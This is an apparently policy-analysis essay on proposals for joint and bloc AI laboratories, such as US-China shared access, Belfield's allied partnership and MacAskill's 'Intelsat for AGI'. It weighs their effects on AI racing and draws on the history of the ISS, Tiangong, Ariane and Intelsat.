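Engineers from rival companies leak secrets when they meet at Silicon Valley house parties. Goldstein and Salib point out that the companies count these leaks as a loss, but two states that need to advance together should welcome them. In a joint laboratory, each researcher's ideas would add to both countries' knowledge.

Each member would still have a reason to save its best ideas for its national lab. Suppose A has an idea that saves a month of work. If A shares it with the joint laboratory, B saves a month too. If A keeps it, A's lab moves a month ahead of B's, and in Gan's contest between two equal labs, its chance of winning rises from 50% to almost 52%. Ten such ideas would raise it to 68%. B has the same incentive, so both may hold back ideas even if both would prefer that everyone shared.

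Good researchers may prefer to take their ideas wherever they find the best pay, the best colleagues and the most compute. Goldstein and Salib want the joint laboratory to offer all three, but a national lab that is nearly as well equipped could compete for the same people.

Running the laboratory together solves part of the credibility problem. If B's engineers help train the shared model, A can't easily pass off an inferior version as the real one. But those engineers wouldn't see what A was training elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib argue that a secret model makes a promise to share worthless. It would also mean the joint laboratory was no longer the best, and B wouldn't know.

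B would therefore need some way to check A's national lab. Gan describes a proposal that would allow this, the AI Futures Project's Plan A for the United States and China. Each country would declare its compute and open up its research, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. Most of the reassurance would then come from the inspections, which the two countries could set up without a joint laboratory. The laboratory would add access to the models, so a state that found it was falling behind could do something about it.

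Regular copying would also limit the damage if one member cheated or left. Suppose both countries receive the latest model in March and A withdraws in June. B keeps the March model, so it loses only the laboratory's progress since then, plus anything A had been hiding.

### How long a lead lasts

Whether three months is a serious loss depends on how fast AI is improving. Gan's companion paper on agreements between states starts with a six-month lag, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At that point, the leader has just built an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and the follower's gap is only about 6% of the distance from there to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

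Because progress accelerates, the same delay leaves a follower much further behind later in the takeoff. If a lab followed the leader's path exactly six months behind, it would be only 29% of the way through the takeoff when the leader finished. With a three-month delay, it would be halfway. A joint laboratory that gave its members each new model a few months late might reassure them now but leave them far behind near the end of the takeoff, when they would have most reason to worry.

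A leader gives up less by joining the laboratory if it expects to lose its lead soon anyway. In the companion paper, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. If both countries first paused for two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute would have grown during the pause even though its models hadn't improved. The follower may need the laboratory less than it appears to, since in this calibration most of its initial progress already comes from the leader's ideas.

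Accounts of the American lead over China vary. Donald Trump has said the United States is leading "by a lot", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees the United States is ahead but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither man gives the lead in months. The gap may be larger in chips than in models. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls China "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

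### Whether the United States and China would agree

The equal split of inference compute would probably be the hardest part of the proposal to negotiate. According to TechRadar, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence, and they have ordered few. On 16 November 2026, the US government tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using better American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

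An American negotiator could also object that the split would strengthen China's national labs. The chips that run a finished model can also help train the next one. In Gan's companion paper, equal compute lets the follower catch a halted leader in little more than a third of the time. The chips China would need to make full use of the shared model would also reduce the American lead outside the joint laboratory.

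The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). The talks stalled, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise both countries to send technical experts along with senior officials (2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

A new round of talks began in September 2026 with a session led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's UDN. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to continue the talks. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume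 by November.

In a speech in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). According to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he has also suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state groups.

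Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. China's account promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. UDN reported that the next session of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November.

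None of these talks is about building AI together. The experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting incidents but no technological cooperation. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest and to exclude export controls and access to American models. Goldstein and Salib's plan, however, requires agreement on both.

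American officials also want to be first, and the plan asks them to give that up. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is the administration's name for AI), Frudd reports. Goldstein and Salib see the stakes in much the same way, but they conclude that neither state should risk losing, while the administration concludes that the United States must win. A government confident of winning has little use for insurance against coming second, and the United States would be the member with the most to contribute.

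China's interest is uncertain for a different reason. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations linked to the United States have largely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance to allow H200 sales. If China is not racing, a joint laboratory has less racing to prevent there. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, and statements such as Trump's make this more likely. An offer of shared access would probably help more before that happens than after.

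A joint lab would have some existing cooperation to build on. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that joint American and Chinese research on AI governance increased even as cooperation on policy broke down. The researchers share concepts and technical knowledge rather than frontier models, so neither side gives away a lead by taking part.

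*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends a smaller exchange, in which the two states tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. This would help each judge whether the other was approaching something dangerous, and it could be a first step toward inspections. A state that learned it was behind would still have no access to the better model and might speed up. But a state that had overestimated its rival could safely slow down, and neither would have to hand over chips or model weights.

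Haydn Belfield, who has compared several institutions for governing frontier AI, rejects a joint US-China project. If he is right, shared access can insure only countries already on good terms, which have much less to fear from each other's labs.

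## Laboratories open to one bloc, and how rivals outside respond

Belfield instead proposes a laboratory that the United States would lead and its allies would help fund. Most other proposals also leave out at least one main rival, usually China. The excluded rival gets no share in the models and faces a group of states that may be stronger together than apart.

Suppose again that winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth 40, so that each state faces a race pressure of 60, the difference between the two. A, its ally C and their rival B each have a national lab. A and C then set up a bloc laboratory and promise to share its models with each other. If C now values a victory by A at 90, its pressure to race against A falls to 10. But B may expect a worse defeat from two states that have pooled their chips and engineers. If B now values losing at 20, its race pressure rises to 80. A's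 lab will slow down if it was racing to beat C, but not if it was racing to beat B.

### The security dilemma

A state is in a security dilemma when protecting itself makes another state feel less safe. For example, state A builds missiles because it is afraid of state B. B sees the missiles but can't tell that A built them out of fear, so it builds more of its own. A ends up less safe than before, although neither state wanted a war.

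Rendall and colleagues warn of an intense security dilemma over superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because the first state to build it might be able to dominate the world. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that attempts to measure its abilities are often wrong. A government that is unsure of its rival's strength may well overestimate it.

A bloc laboratory could look threatening to rivals outside it even if its members wanted it only for medical research and careful testing. Rivals would see the members combine their chips and engineers behind strict security. The measures that kept out rivals' spies would also stop rivals from checking what the laboratory was for.

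We can use the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the danger depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, to estimate roughly how much B's alarm could matter. Suppose μ is again 1, the bloc has three labs, the outsider has one, and enmity starts at 0.5.

| What the bloc does | Teams | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merges its three labs into one | 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
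| Merges them, and enmity doubles | 2 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Keeps them and adds a joint laboratory | 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Adds a joint laboratory, and enmity rises by half | 5 | 0.75 | 73% |

In this example, the merger leaves so few teams that even maximum enmity would only return the danger to its earlier level. A coexistence design adds a team, so enmity would have to fall by a fifth just to keep the danger at 50%, and leaving out the main rival will probably raise enmity instead. The model is crude here because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it can't represent allies growing closer while rivals grow further apart. It also omits the extra capability of a merged laboratory.

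### Four plans

Belfield describes his partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, sets out the bridge-power plan. The European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a monopoly design, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

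| Plan | Members | Main rivals outside | Aim | Stated effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allied partnership | The United States, allied democracies and Western companies | China | Frontier models, up to AGI | A clear lead lowers the pressure to race |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies with AI talent and compute | The United States and China | Sovereignty, guaranteed access and a say in global rules | Competition for researchers encourages responsible development |
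| European laboratory | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first | The United States and China | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | A public mission avoids much of the companies' dangerous competition |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies, with others free to join | China, unless it joins | AGI and then superintelligence | A monopoly gives its owners time to slow down |

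Belfield's partnership would start beside the existing labs and might eventually absorb them. The members would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model under strict testing. If that went well, they would repeat it at a larger scale, and only afterwards bring in the remaining Western projects, without a ban. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or perhaps exclusively, and the partnership could pass them on once it had moved to a newer generation. Belfield thinks this might reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one.

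The order of these steps affects the race because Western companies would stop competing with each other only near the end, while China could see the partnership and react to it from the start.

The bridge powers would start much further back. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The bridge powers' laboratory would therefore probably start by trying to catch up, though the plan is for it to reach the frontier through better methods as well as more chips. Its supporters think it could strengthen its members' bargaining position with Washington and Beijing even if it never took the lead.

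They also hope for a "race-to-the-top", in which other labs behave more responsibly to avoid losing researchers to the partnership. This would work only if good researchers are scarce and care enough about responsible development to move for it. A lab with much better equipment or higher pay could still keep its researchers.

Neither superpower would have much to fear from a laboratory so far behind. The partnership would depend on American chips, at least at first, so if the laboratory began to catch up, the United States could refuse to sell them rather than race.

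### Europe's laboratory and what the EU has funded

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations argue that a European laboratory would avoid many of the leading companies' "dangerous competitive dynamics" because it would serve society instead of shareholders. But they also warn that this might be the EU's last chance to catch up, and they wanted the laboratory to compete with the leading companies by 2026, a deadline that would give even a public body reasons to hurry.

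The EU has so far put most of its effort into computing power. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 paper by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, counted about 32,000 specialised AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

By November 2025, the EU's commitments had passed €20 billion, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer was running with 24,000 chips, and France was due to open another large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The EU also planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if each chip only matched an H100, the five sites together would have more than twice the same paper's October 2025 total for China. But the EU's chips would be split across five sites, and China will have added more of its own by then.

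A laboratory needs more than chips. The Centre for Future Generations objects that the EU's AI Factories, an earlier programme that gives start-ups and academics access to supercomputers, are too small and scattered for frontier work and have no targeted research strategy. It sees more promise in the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Commission has announced, and told the Commission that RAISE could become the proposed laboratory's research hub if well designed. Until the EU has a team that trains frontier models on its new chips, its spending gives American and Chinese labs little reason to speed up.

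At least one supporter of a public laboratory has had second thoughts. In 2026, a commenter on an article in Silicon Continent, a newsletter about the European economy, claimed to have co-written the "CERN for AI" piece that the article cites. The commenter had "definitely moved away" from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly with frontier labs, but still thought Europe should build more compute. The commenter gave no name or title, so the piece may not be one of the Centre's.

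Another reader asked why Europe should spend a lot of money to join an unprofitable fight between frontier labs. The newsletter replied that it didn't want Europe to join that fight, and recommended staying several tiers behind as one way for Europe to keep its options open. A laboratory that followed this advice would add little to the race, but it would give its members weak insurance, because their models would be well behind the best.

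### The monopoly contrast

MacAskill borrows his design from Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Members would stop training frontier models on their own and pay for a single project, which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. His draft treaty is less strict than his summary, since it would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations if the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

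The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary, the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. The founders would also hold switches that could shut down the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project after it had built AGI.

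Forethought's Intelsat plan offers outsiders more than Belfield's partnership does. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that trained frontier models anyway would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier.

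This offer could reduce the pressure on China to race by making second place easier to accept. But China would have to give up its own frontier models and trust a project in which the United States held most of the votes. A government that already feared American power might see the offer as a demand to disarm. MacAskill concedes that his design is less likely to include China than a United Nations project, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

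MacAskill also wants the project to train models on perhaps three or ten times as much compute as anyone would otherwise use, so that it gets decisively ahead. AGI would then arrive sooner, but he would accept that in return for more control over its development, because he thinks the ability to pause even for a few months could be hugely valuable.

### A laboratory as a threat

The United States might prefer to build AGI without sharing control, so MacAskill lists ways its allies could press for a say. They could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or threaten to build their own rival project, an "Airbus for AGI" named after Europe's aircraft maker. If they had enough time to build it, they could also threaten to race faster, cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China.

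In this plan, the rival laboratory is useful as a threat because it could make the race worse. If the threat worked, the allies would join the American project and would not need to build the laboratory.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a milder response. If the United States insisted on going alone, its allies could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. Withholding these resources from an American project would slow it relative to China's. Belfield thinks this gives the allies some leverage, but he doubts they would use it, because those in East Asia rely on the United States to defend them against China. MacAskill answers that the threats might not have to be very credible, since his plan asks the United States to give up so little.

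Bargaining in this way is risky. To convince Washington, the allies would have to buy chips and hire researchers, and American companies might speed up as soon as they expected a new competitor. If Washington still refused, the allies would have to start racing or admit they had been bluffing.

### One Western project instead of several

Belfield's and MacAskill's plans could both lead to a single Western frontier project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how such a project would affect racing.

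Western developers would race each other less, though perhaps not much less. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could restrain several companies through regulation without merging them. Competition also does some good, because rival companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products when customers want and can recognise them.

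The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute would speed up the merged project and could lengthen its lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project down. China might merge its own labs in response, possibly with more success. It might also try to delay the Western project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

The merged project could protect its model weights better than several companies could, but it would also attract more determined attempts to steal them. If China stole the latest model, it would close much of the gap.

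Forethought's best guess in this note is that a single Western project would intensify racing between the United States and China. Forethought concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that such a project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives he considers feasible. He shares the worry about concentrated power, but he compares his plan partly with an American government project, which would concentrate power in one country.

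Adding a joint laboratory alongside the existing ones would slow the race within the West less than merging them would, because the companies would keep competing. It might alarm China just as much as a merger, especially if the new laboratory were large and led by the United States.

### Whether a lead buys time

Supporters of a Western project reply that only a developer with a long lead has time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024. He wanted the United States to get well ahead so that it could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous stage, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

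Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Western labs would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger brought the Western date forward to month 20 and China's stayed the same, the lead would grow from six months to ten. The merged project could then spend four more months on testing and still finish in month 24, six months ahead.

If China responds by merging its own labs and finishes in month 26, the lead is six months again, and the West can no longer do the extra testing without cutting into that lead. If China finishes in month 25, the West's lead is shorter than before the merger. The merger lengthens the lead only if it saves the West more months than China's response saves China.

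Even a longer lead helps only if whoever holds it is willing to slow down. Forethought points out that a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped, since it has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

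They also question his assumption that China would wait. States have sometimes started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think such a war is unlikely for now, because superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most policymakers and because both countries have nuclear weapons. They consider an attack more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The rival could therefore be most tempted to attack just when a lead was most useful for safety work.

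Belfield argues that a laboratory with several members would frighten China less than a purely American one. A single leader could plan a surprise attack in secret, but would struggle to involve several governments and companies without being discovered. The members would also have to tell each other when a training run was due to start and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of this to China, along with edited safety results.

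This is a good reason to prefer an allied laboratory to an American one, but it doesn't show that China would be calmer than if neither were built. Belfield expects the partnership to keep the best chips from China, as export controls do now, and accepts that China could feel threatened. Advance notice of a training run might reassure Beijing that no attack is imminent, but it wouldn't ease its concern about falling further behind each year.

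### Whether there is a race to win

How much harm a bloc laboratory does by provoking China depends on how fast China is already developing AI. If China is moving as fast as its chips allow, the laboratory can't speed it up much, and a Western lead is more valuable. If China is moving more slowly, a laboratory founded to win a race could cause China to start racing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and because China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. But a secret programme would leave few public signs, and a country short of advanced chips could look restrained when it was unable to go faster.

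Chinese officials have to judge American intentions from similar evidence, some of it alarming. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chinese officials who remembered that advice could easily take a US-led laboratory for the start of such a programme, whatever safety commitments its charter contained.

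Rendall and colleagues would rather see the two countries work together on safety research, which they think might succeed even where more ambitious agreements failed. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. A bloc laboratory could likewise publish what it learned about controlling AI systems while keeping its model weights secret. China would still be outside and behind, but it would have some evidence that the laboratory was really working on safety.

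## Space agencies: joint programmes beside national ones

States have run joint space programmes alongside their own since the 1960s, sometimes with their main rivals as members and sometimes without them. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that MacAskill's plan borrows from one of these programmes, the satellite organisation Intelsat. We can use the programmes' histories to check whether a shared programme eases rivalry among its members, and whether excluding a rival leads that rival to build its own.

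### Russia joins the space station

By 1993, the United States had been planning a space station with Europe, Japan and Canada for nine years without launching any of it. In June, the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had a working station, Mir, and plans for a successor, but very little money.

In September the two governments agreed to build one station together. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, the United States promised Russia $400 million over four years and let it launch more Western communications satellites. In return, Russia promised not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military use, which meant giving up a growing and profitable market. Russia formally joined the project in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Joins Space Station Project; U.S. Shuttle to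 Include Cosmonaut*.

The promise grew out of a dispute over India, which had ordered rocket engines from Russia and the technology to make them. American officials feared that India would use the technology for missiles. In July, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that American officials had offered Russia the prospect of "billions" in contracts if it stopped the deal. Russia froze the sale and agreed to renegotiate it. It could still ship some engines, but not the know-how and equipment India would need to put the technology to wide military use. Vice President Al Gore then invited the Russian prime minister to talks on space, which the two sides had postponed because of the dispute. An official American statement, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, also says the missile agreement cleared the way for cooperation in space.

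*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a 1995 report by a research office of the US Congress, puts NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for fiscal years 1994 to 1997. American officials also expected the cooperation to make Russia more stable economically and politically. They worried that Russian rocket engineers who were no longer being paid would go to work for countries such as Iran and North Korea, and contracts for the station helped keep them employed at home.

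The United States was therefore buying restraint as well as hardware. It could similarly offer a place in a joint AI laboratory in return for inspections or a promise not to sell model weights. However, Russia kept its promise only partly. In 2000, Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia because it suspected Russian organisations of helping Iran's missile programme. India developed its own engine of the disputed type and first flew it successfully in 2014, so the agreement may have delayed India by many years but did not stop it from obtaining the technology.

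It is harder to show that the station reduced rivalry, because most of the rivalry had ended before the station began. Prospects for cooperation in space had been improving since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. An earlier joint project, the 1975 docking of American and Soviet spacecraft, also took place during a thaw in the Cold War, but The Moscow Times' *US Russian relations on the high frontier* recounts that tensions soon returned and the two programmes stopped working together.

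The International Space Station reduced the number of competing projects. Russia gave up its plan for a separate successor to Mir and used the main module from that plan in the joint station. In the earlier models, this would be closer to a merger than to an added competitor, although Russia and the United States kept their own rockets, agencies and military satellites.

The joint station has also outlasted the good relations that produced it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two agencies kept flying each other's astronauts. But by then Russia had agreed to build a lunar base with China and was planning a new station of its own. The partners stayed together partly because neither could easily run the station alone, since the American side supplies most of the electricity and the Russian side most of the propulsion. Two states that each held a copy of the same AI model could end their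 partnership much more easily.

The partnership also helped the American programme survive. The Federation of American Scientists (1993) thought that Russia's entry had given human spaceflight a new geopolitical purpose and would broaden its political support. A joint AI laboratory might likewise make it politically harder for its members to cut back frontier development, even if none of them felt pressure to race.

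### China builds its own station

China never became a partner in the International Space Station, and it now has its own station, Tiangong. The dates do not fit very well with the idea that exclusion led China to build it, though people who worry about bloc laboratories could take the case as proof that exclusion creates rivals.

China's leadership approved its crewed space programme in September 1992, a year before the United States and Russia agreed to build a station together. The plan was to build a spacecraft for astronauts, then a small orbiting laboratory, then a permanent station. China launched its first astronaut in 2003 and approved the detailed plan for the station in 2010.

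The US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in April 2011 and has kept renewing it. It prevents NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. China launched its first small orbiting laboratory five months later, far too soon for the amendment to have caused it. China then launched the main module of its Tiangong space station in 2021 and two more modules in 2022.

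Excluding China probably did more to keep its space programme separate than to start it. The American-led partnership had left China out long before 2011, and in 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to take part in the international station. An early invitation might still have persuaded China to drop the third stage of its plan, as Russia dropped its successor to Mir. But Russia joined when it could hardly pay its engineers, whereas China had a growing economy and wanted the technology for itself.

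Tiangong, China's space station, is a poor guide to how a bloc laboratory that excluded China would affect the AI race. Chinese AI companies already exist, so the question is whether exclusion would speed them up. Tiangong took 30 years from approval to completion, which doesn't suggest that exclusion made China hurry.

The Wolf Amendment has had a clearer effect on small exchanges. In 2021, when the United States and China both had spacecraft orbiting Mars, NASA notified Congress before exchanging orbital data with China to avoid a collision. If members of a bloc laboratory adopted similar rules to prevent leaks, they would need to exempt safety findings, or warnings might arrive too late.

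### The race back to the Moon

The American and Chinese lunar programmes look much more like a race. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in a speech in October 2026 that the agency would not "sit idly by", according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026). He thinks China could have astronauts on the Moon within three years, according to JC's *NASA alerta que corrida para voltar à Lua será "acirrada* (2026). Nautilus' *The U.S.‑China Moon Race Has Reached a Critical Stage* (2026) sets out both schedules and reports that neither country is clearly ahead.

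| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April | Officials published a roadmap in November |
| 2027 | Astronauts practise docking with test landers in Earth orbit | New spacecraft makes a test flight to Tiangong |
| 2028 | First crewed landing | Lander descends to the Moon and takes off again without a crew |
| 2029 | | Spacecraft and lander dock in lunar orbit without a crew |
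| Before 2030 | | First crewed landing |

The American date depends on landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, neither of which has ever touched down anywhere. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will choose between them only when tests show which is better. In May, a Blue Origin rocket exploded and badly damaged the company's only launch pad.

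The American programme has foreign partners, and a European astronaut will fly on the 2027 mission. One of its main joint projects was the Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in lunar orbit with parts from Europe, Japan and Canada. Isaacman cancelled it as part of his response to China's progress, according to Таралеж's *Китай планира да изпрати астронавти на Луната преди 2030 г*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by Ars Technica. The article also says that the American landing could still slip to 2030 or later.

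A government that feels a rival catching up may therefore take money and staff away from a joint project, just when its supporters hope the project will calm everyone. The effect of rivalry on safety is less clear. Isaacman insists that NASA will not compromise safety. China plans no crewed flight around the Moon before the landing, so the first Chinese astronauts to leave low Earth orbit will be the ones who try to land. But China might have chosen that plan to save money even without an American rival.

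### How a launch condition helped produce Ariane

In the early 1960s, Western Europe had two joint space organisations, ELDO for rockets and ESRO for research. The historian Venditti (2019) writes that both "tended to limp along", with constant financial and managerial problems. ELDO's rocket had a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage, and it never put a satellite into orbit. France, meanwhile, launched its own satellite in 1965 on a national rocket, Diamant.

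France and West Germany also wanted a communications satellite. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* traces their joint project, Symphonie, to an agreement that de Gaulle and Adenauer signed in 1963. The CIA's memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (December 1970) describes two satellites for a fixed position over the Atlantic. Europe had no rocket that could put them there.

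The United States did, but it was also the main backer of Intelsat, which ran a worldwide satellite system for its members. A declassified American paper in the National Archives argues that nobody could set up a regional system without a launch, so controlling launches was Washington's only way to protect Intelsat. It recommends refusing to launch any communications satellite whose use would conflict with Intelsat's objectives. Its drafters expected that if Canada got a launch without such conditions, France would immediately ask for the same for Symphonie.

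The Europeans were willing to consider giving up their own rocket, but in 1971 the US secretary of state told President Nixon that they insisted on launch guarantees for their regional satellites in return (Rogers, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). One of his officials objected that guarantees might conflict with American obligations to Intelsat or endanger its finances. State Department correspondence from the same negotiations shows that the assurances offered depended on what Intelsat's members decided about each satellite.

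This is the insurance argument in another form. Europe wanted guaranteed access to rockets, a technology in which the United States was ahead, and might have stopped building its own if the guarantee had been firm. But the guarantee came with conditions. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says that the United States would launch the Symphonie satellites only with a "draconian non-compete clause", and that this hardened Europe's resolve to build a rocket. Ministers from ten countries approved Ariane on 31 July 1973. The Symphonie satellites flew on American rockets in 1974 and 1975, and Ariane first flew at the end of 1979.

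ArianeGroup builds the rocket, so it has an interest in telling the story this way. France had wanted an independent launcher for years, and Europe was already trying to build one before the dispute. Still, American documents from before the decision show that both sides saw launch guarantees and the European rocket as alternatives.

Several plans for a joint AI laboratory would steer the best chips to the laboratory and away from competitors, as the United States did with launches. Those left without chips would then have a stronger reason to make their own. Europe took more than six years to go from deciding to build its own rocket to first flying it, so withholding chips might work for the few years that matter most in an AI race but still create a competitor eventually.

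European countries had to bargain with one another to approve Ariane. A historical study by the European Space Agency (ESA) describes a package deal that combined the rocket, which France wanted, with coordination of national programmes and a laboratory to fly in the American space shuttle. The deal led to ESA's founding in 1975.

Contracts for Ariane went to companies in each country in proportion to what its government paid, according to SpaceDaily's *Thirty five years of Ariane*. ESA still applies this principle, which it calls geographical return. It divides a country's share of the contracts by its share of the contributions, and a result well below 1 means the country is owed more work. If a member pays 20% and its companies receive 15%, the result is 0.75, and ESA tries to steer later contracts to those companies. France paid for more than 60% of Ariane's development, so French companies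 did most of the work, and the French space agency managed the development.

The rule makes it easier for governments to pay into a joint programme, because the money comes back to their own industry. It also builds up national companies. If a joint AI laboratory adopted the rule, each member's payments would support chip makers, data centres and perhaps AI developers at home. Those developers could include the national labs whose race the joint laboratory was supposed to slow.

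ESA works beside the French, German and Italian space agencies, which represent their governments in ESA and decide which of its optional programmes to pay for. The joint launcher programme largely replaced national ones, and France retired its Diamant rocket in 1975, but national satellite programmes continued. France built its SPOT observation satellites with Belgium and Sweden, and France, Germany and Italy all later acquired military observation satellites outside ESA. The three countries shared projects that none could afford alone, but kept national control of those that mattered most for defence. Many governments would see frontier AI as too expensive to develop alone, but would also want to keep control of it for defence.

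Europe and the United States worked together even while Ariane competed with American rockets for commercial customers. In 1985, European ministers agreed to spend $2.6 billion on a module for the American space station, though the Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned* predicted hard bargaining over contracts and who would benefit from the technology.

### Intelsat's clause on separate systems

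Of these cases, Intelsat comes closest to a joint programme designed to coexist with national ones, because its founding treaty dealt directly with members who wanted to run their own systems. The United States had started it in 1964. In *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, Schwartz (1986) lists among the American aims sharing the cost with other rich countries, keeping developing countries away from a possible Soviet system and preserving the American lead.

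When Intelsat's members negotiated a permanent treaty between 1969 and 1971, the United States wanted to forbid any other satellite system for international public communications. France led a group that wanted regional systems. These countries feared for their sovereignty and thought Intelsat gave too few contracts to companies outside the United States. The compromise, in force from February 1973, allowed separate systems subject to consultation.

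Under Article XIV(d) of the Intelsat treaty, a member planning a separate international system had to give Intelsat all relevant information and consult its assembly, to ensure that the system would not interfere technically or cause "significant economic harm". The assembly had six months to respond, but the treaty provides only for "recommendations" (text from the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005) describes the clause as a veto, but adds that Intelsat probably could not enforce one. The treaty also exempted systems built solely for national security.

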